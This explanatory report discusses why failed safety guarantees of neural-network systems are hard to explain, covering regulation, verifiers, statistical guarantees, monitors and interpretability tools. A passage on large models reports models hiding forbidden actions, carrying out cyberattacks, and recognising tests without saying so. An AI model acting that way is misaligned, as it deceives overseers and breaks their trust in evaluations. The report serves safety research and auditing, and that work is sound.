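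#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as high-risk the safety components in critical infrastructure, such as transport, and AI-based safety components of products, such as software in robot-assisted surgery. The Commission says that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, but its example is someone unfairly rejected for a job or a benefit rather than a developer looking for a fault.

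The Act's first eight bans on particular uses took effect in February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that already needed safety approval. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval to the simplified rules in June 2026. Developers should therefore take their deadlines from the amended Act. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) notes that further rules began to apply on 2 December 2026.

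For aircraft and cars, the Act applies mainly through each sector's own rules. EASA presents its proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so most aircraft developers will encounter those requirements through aviation rules.

#### Does anyone have to explain a failed guarantee?

The AI Act does not specifically require developers to explain a failed proof. Its closest provision is Article 20, which applies once a high-risk system is on the market or in use. The provider must immediately investigate the causes if it learns that the system presents a risk. A counterexample discovered after deployment could trigger this duty if it revealed a real danger, but one that the developers found and repaired before release would not.

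In aviation, the software guideline DO-178C includes the objective that test results are correct and discrepancies explained, and its formal methods supplement sets the same objective for the results of formal analysis. A developer who relied on the supplement would therefore have to account for a failed proof. However, these guidelines assume conventional software, in which engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement and explaining a discrepancy usually means finding the faulty line or requirement. They do not specify how far a developer must trace the cause of a failure in a neural network, where "the network drives too fast between 2 and 4 m" and "the simulator ran the network five times too often" could both pass as explanations.

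## Failures that remain hard to explain

Developers can't always trace a failed guarantee to a definite cause such as a simulator's timing. They may lack the information, the computation may take too long, or the cause may not match any concept people have. In most of these cases, they can still get a partial explanation.

### "Unknown" verdicts

When a verifier returns "unknown", the developer does not get a counterexample, which would provide at least one state to examine. The network may be safe, unsafe or too close to the limit for the verifier to decide.

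Suppose a network drives the toy car at v = −1.99p and makes a decision every 0.5 seconds. By the next decision the car is at p − 0.995p = 0.005p. This is above zero, so the network satisfies the rule at every position, but only by a small margin. A crude verifier that bounds position and velocity separately can prove the rule for positions from a to b only if a − 0.995b is above zero, so b can be at most about 0.5% larger than a. To cover the range from 1 to 4 m, it must split the range into 277 pieces. For the slower network v = −p, three pieces are enough. If a network had five inputs and each needed 277 pieces, the total would be about 1.6 trillion. Better verifiers need far fewer pieces, but a small safety margin makes verification harder for them too.

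Even when the verifier runs out of time, it has proved a limit on how far the car can go over the edge. Suppose it stops after dividing the range from 1 to 4 m into 30 equal pieces. It can't prove the rule for any of them, but its worst bound is 1 − 0.995 × 1.1 = −0.0945 m, so from anywhere in this range the car will be at most 9.5 cm over the edge by the next decision. If the real drop begins 10 cm beyond the line that the specification treats as the edge, the developer has the proof they need for this range. Otherwise, they still know how bad the failure could be and which positions remain undecided.

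This kind of partial answer becomes less useful as networks grow. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) estimate that approximate verifiers can handle about 10,000 hidden units, while the networks in real systems have millions. Verifiers have improved since then, but the standard explanations for De Palma and colleagues' largest network consisted entirely of pixels for which the verifier had run out of time, so they described the verifier's limits more than the network.

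### When the guarantee is a failure rate

Bensalem and colleagues think that a guarantee of no failures at all is infeasible in practice, because nobody can foresee everything the environment will do. They propose statistical guarantees of this form:

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

Here err is the true error rate, ε is the highest rate the guarantee allows, and δ is the small risk that the data behind the guarantee were misleading.

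Suppose ε is 1% and the car fails in 3 of 100 test runs. That is three times the permitted rate, but it could easily be bad luck. If the true rate is q and the runs are independent, the chance of exactly k failures in n runs is C(n, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The table gives these probabilities for 100 runs and a true rate of exactly 1%.

| Failures in 100 runs | Chance of at least this many |
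|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.3% |

About one series of tests in 13 would therefore include three or more failures even if the guarantee were true. More runs would show whether the failures were due to chance. If the guarantee were true, the probability of the car failing in 30 or more of 1,000 runs would be less than one in a million, so a developer who saw that many failures could stop attributing them to chance.

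Suppose a system guaranteed to crash in at most 1% of runs crashes in 30 out of 1,000. No single run is the failure of the guarantee. The guarantee permits about ten crashes, so there are about 20 too many, but nothing distinguishes those 20 from the rest. A developer could explain each of the 30 crashes correctly and still not know why the rate is 3%.

A guarantee may fail because some conditions have become more common, which no single run can show. Suppose the car fails in 8% of runs in rain and 0.2% of runs in dry weather. If it rains in 10% of runs, the overall failure rate is 0.8% + 0.18% = 0.98%, and the guarantee holds. If the operator then moves the car to a city where it rains in 40% of runs, the rate rises to 3.2% + 0.12% = 3.32%. The guarantee now fails because it rains more often, although the network and the cause of each crash are the same as before.

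A developer can find this out by calculating the failure rate separately for each condition, as long as someone recorded the weather and there are enough failures to compare. This is probably the most useful explanation of a failed statistical guarantee available now.

Bensalem and colleagues also divide a network's error rate into three parts, each of which calls for a different remedy:

- The estimation error is the gap between this network and the best network with the same architecture. Better training can reduce it.
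- The approximation error is the gap between that best network and the best possible classifier. A different architecture can reduce it.
- The Bayes error is what remains even for the best possible classifier, for example because people disagree about what an image shows. Only better data can reduce it.

Nobody can calculate these parts exactly for a real network, because nobody has the best possible classifier to compare it with. A developer can estimate them roughly by training the same network for longer, then training a larger one, then having several people label the same images.

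#### A monitor made of boxes

Since failures of neural networks are so easy to find, Bensalem and colleagues don't expect a network to earn such a guarantee by itself. They propose to run it alongside a monitor, which developers would build and use as follows:

1. Record the network's inputs, or its internal features for them, and note which decisions were right.
2. Group similar records and draw a box around each group. A positive box contains good decisions and a negative box contains bad ones.
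3. During operation, accept a decision if the new input falls in a positive box, and reject it if the input falls in a negative one.
4. For each box, calculate how often its label could be wrong. Separately, estimate how often new inputs will fall inside the boxes at all.

For the fourth step, they suggest tools such as Hoeffding's inequality. With n independent samples, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). To be 99% sure that the true rate is no more than 5 percentage points above the observed one, a developer needs about 920 samples in a box, or about 23,000 for 1 percentage point. The samples should be new, because a box drawn around known good decisions will look reliable when tested on those same decisions.

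Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two estimates into one guarantee to future work. They also point out that a monitor that rejects everything is perfectly safe but useless. The monitor helps explain failures because a rejected input comes with a set of similar inputs on which the network went wrong, which gives the developer somewhere to start.

### The cost of computing an explanation

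Some explanations exist but take too long to find. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects proven results on this problem and adds new ones. It focuses mainly on the closest counterfactual, the smallest change to an input that changes the network's output.

For ReLU networks, deciding whether there is a counterfactual within a given distance is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterfactual takes only one run of the network. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can quickly decide whether one exists for every network. Trying every combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs takes about a million runs, and with 60 inputs it takes about 10¹⁸.

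Artelt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best counterfactual is intractable in the worst case. They score a counterfactual by adding the error in the output to a penalty for the size of the change, so lower scores are better. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a score within a factor of 2^p(n) of the best one, where n is the number of units and p is any polynomial. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a network, so an algorithm with such a guarantee would also solve the puzzle. The result holds for networks with a single hidden layer, so making a network shallower does not remove the problem.

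An earlier result they cite, about distance alone, shows that any fast algorithm will sometimes return a counterfactual about ln n times as far away as the closest one. The factor is about 7 with 1,000 units and about 14 with a million.

Finding the smallest set of inputs that is enough to determine the output is probably even harder, because just checking a proposed set requires proving that the output stays the same for every value of the other inputs. FaVeX avoids some of this work because its explanations need not be the smallest possible.

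Under these results, a large network may still be explainable and a small one may still be hard to explain, because the number of inputs matters as much as the number of units. A network with two inputs and one layer of 100 ReLU units has at most 5,051 linear pieces, and a program can search them all. With 20 inputs, the limit is about 7 × 10²⁰. This is another reason controllers that read a few distances and speeds are easier to explain than those that read a camera. The new proofs cover only the worst case and discrete inputs, such as whether an obstacle is present. Artelt and colleagues say that continuous inputs remain largely unexplored and that there are no complexity results for counterfactuals based on causal models.

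One recommendation is to accept a good enough counterfactual instead of searching for the closest one. A developer can improve a mediocre counterfactual with little computation by undoing its changes to the input one at a time and keeping each reversal that preserves the new output. With 100 changes, one pass takes 100 runs of the network. The result may not be the closest counterfactual, but it will contain fewer irrelevant changes that could mislead the developer. If an application needs the closest one, developers may have to use a model for which it is easy to find, such as a decision tree.

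### Failures without a human concept

A computer can also find an explanation that no person can put into words. For example, a simple network might take a camera image with 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports a clear road if the total is positive. For one image the total is 0.5.

If every pixel can change by at most 0.01, which nobody would notice, each pixel can lower the total by only 0.0001. At least 5,000 pixels must change in the right direction to change the answer. An attribution method would give all 10,000 pixels scores of the same size. The complete explanation, the list of 10,000 weights, is correct but matches nothing a person would recognise, such as a shadow or a skid mark.

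Real networks are more complicated, but they make similar mistakes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly, so that the network gives a different answer. Bensalem and colleagues note that a network's units, unlike the variables in ordinary software, have no clear meaning. Tests that check which parts of the code have run therefore transfer badly to networks, and exercising more units may not expose more faults.

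People may also invent a concept where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 brain imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested so many points that some were bound to give false alarms. For example, testing 10,000 points with a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms on average.

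Méloux and colleagues report that several popular methods, including feature attribution, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against alternatives. A developer can run a similar test by applying the same method to an untrained copy of the network. If the resulting explanation is just as convincing, the original one is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

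Others think networks are easier to interpret than they seemed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examines InceptionV1, an image classifier with a unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same unit when they run out of units. Cammarata instead attributes this to problems with the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, he finds 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret.

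He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, developers will have more concepts to work with, but some failures may still have no name. In the example with 10,000 pixels, the pattern that changes the answer has no clear meaning, even though every input does (the brightness of one point).

When developers can't name the cause of a failure, they can at least collect examples. A set of failing images shows people what to look for, and a monitor made of boxes can recognise similar inputs without anyone describing them. Developers can also work backwards from the danger, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did in the taxiway study, without knowing what in the images causes the wrong estimates.

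### Failures spread over several components

Sometimes every component works as specified and the system still fails. Suppose the toy car's controller always leaves 0.5 m to spare. The position sensor may read up to 0.2 m too high, a late decision may let the car travel up to 0.2 m further, and the motor may overshoot by up to 0.2 m. Engineers test each component and find it within its limit. But when all three errors reach their maximum at once, they add up to 0.6 m, and the car goes 0.1 m over the edge.

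Removing any one of the errors would have saved the car, so the but-for test identifies all three as causes. Yet none of the three teams did anything wrong. The fault is a missing requirement on the total error, for which no team was responsible. It's also hard to find by testing, because a system with ten components has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

If the errors were independent, they would rarely all be large at once, but cold weather might affect all three. Bensalem and colleagues therefore suggest two ways to describe a component's reliability. If its failures are independent of other components' failures, an average error rate over all inputs is enough. If they may be related, the analysis requires an error estimate for the particular input the component is processing. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles overall may miss 20% in fog, when the other sensors are also less reliable.

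Developers can currently get a partial explanation by replaying the log. They replace one component's output with the true value, rerun the rest of the system, and repeat this for every component and then for pairs of components. This shows how much each error contributed. The method requires a record of the true values, which is easy to get in a simulator but often impossible to get on the road.

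### Systems that keep learning

Developers often continue to train a network after release. Bensalem and colleagues describe this as a loop in which runtime monitors detect new situations and developers use these to improve the system. By the time someone investigates a failure, the network that caused it may no longer exist. An update can also invalidate the guarantee and any explanation of why an earlier one failed.

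If the developers kept every version, they can find out when the fault appeared. Suppose the original network handles a certain situation safely and the current one, 1,000 updates later, doesn't. They test the version halfway between the two, then repeat the process in whichever half contains the change. Each test halves the number of updates left to search, so ten tests are enough to find an update that introduced the failure. If the failure came and went several times, the search will find only one of the updates responsible.

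The answer identifies an update and therefore a batch of training data, which is much less to examine than the whole training history. It doesn't explain what the network learned from that batch. The developers could test a suspicion about some of the data by repeating the update without it.

### Very large models

No verifier can prove much about a language model with billions of parameters, and nobody could write a complete specification for one. Its developers therefore seldom have a formal guarantee that could fail. After an incident, they still need to find out why the model acted as it did.

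Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains how this need has changed the work of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside networks such as the company's Claude models. For years the team wanted to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts produce behaviour. In December 2026 it announced a shift towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

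One reason for the change is that models have misbehaved in ways that need to be investigated, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Another is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how it reaches its answers. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

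Google DeepMind's team had made a similar decision a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) were disappointed by the progress of ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks, including their own. They found that most techniques work poorly on large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning, where the important behaviour now occurs. Cammarata is more optimistic and thinks people can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, someone would still have to work out which of those units mattered in a particular incident.

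#### Turning internal activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that puts a language model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers at each step, into words. The tool uses two copies of the model. One learns to turn the numbers into a written description, and the other learns to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate recovery, so the description has to contain information about the internal state.

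They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model had identified the situation as a test, although its written output did not mention this. Even if such a finding explains nothing else, it can help developers know which good results to distrust, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so a description could include invented details as long as the second copy can still recover the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents with other tools.

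The Jacobian lens is another way to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It measures how small changes in the internal state affect the output and averages the results over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar internal states and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor results. In their preliminary tests, the new version revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

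Tools like these can give a developer a readable suggestion of what influenced one action. It's best to treat that suggestion as a set of claims to check, like a language model's explanation of a counterexample. If the text suggests that the model acted because a file name looked like part of a test, the developer can rename the file and run the case again.

### The debate on guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to guarantee the safety of such models without understanding them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes that a verifier check each output of a powerful AI system before it takes effect. The verifier uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the output would affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. The proof doesn't include the AI system's weights.

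Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification will not produce strong guarantees about the real world any time soon. Proofs are about symbols, and they do not establish that the symbols match the world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but their proof covered only bugs in the program. According to one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

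Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and nobody could measure their starting state.

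Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model and a specification only shift the problem to showing that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time studying the threats directly.

*In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by arguing that the world model has to be right but needn't be exact. "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the temperature. For the virus, it would be enough to model each viral protein with each protein on the surface of a human cell, and check whether any of them could get the virus into the cell. If none could, the virus couldn't infect anyone, and there would be no need to simulate the body. Because the check is an over-approximation, it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

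The reply also recommends guaranteed safe AI only for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It excludes chatbots because nobody can formally specify safe conversation. A runtime monitor would switch to a simpler backup system if it detected a departure from the world model.

Such monitoring seems useful even with a guarantee, because it can detect when the guarantee's assumptions no longer hold, though one critic commented that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The same critic objects more convincingly that advocates tend to describe well-understood, closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important.

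The two sides also disagree about how much AI will help. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team reports that language models are making formal verification of software feasible at a much larger scale, which supports the advocates' hopes for the proofs. But Dickson expected AI to help with proofs. His doubts were mainly about the world model and the specification, and better theorem proving doesn't solve those problems.

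The DNA example shows why the failure of such a guarantee could be hard to explain. If the verifier rejects a harmless gene therapy, the developers can trace the rejection to the protein that failed the check and study it. But Dickson points out that DNA can also do harm without forming a virus, for instance if someone inserts it directly into a person's cells. Such a sequence could pass the check on viral proteins even if the proof and the world model were both correct. The developers would have no counterexample, because the specification didn't cover this kind of harm. They would probably learn of the gap only from the accident or from someone who had thought of it beforehand.
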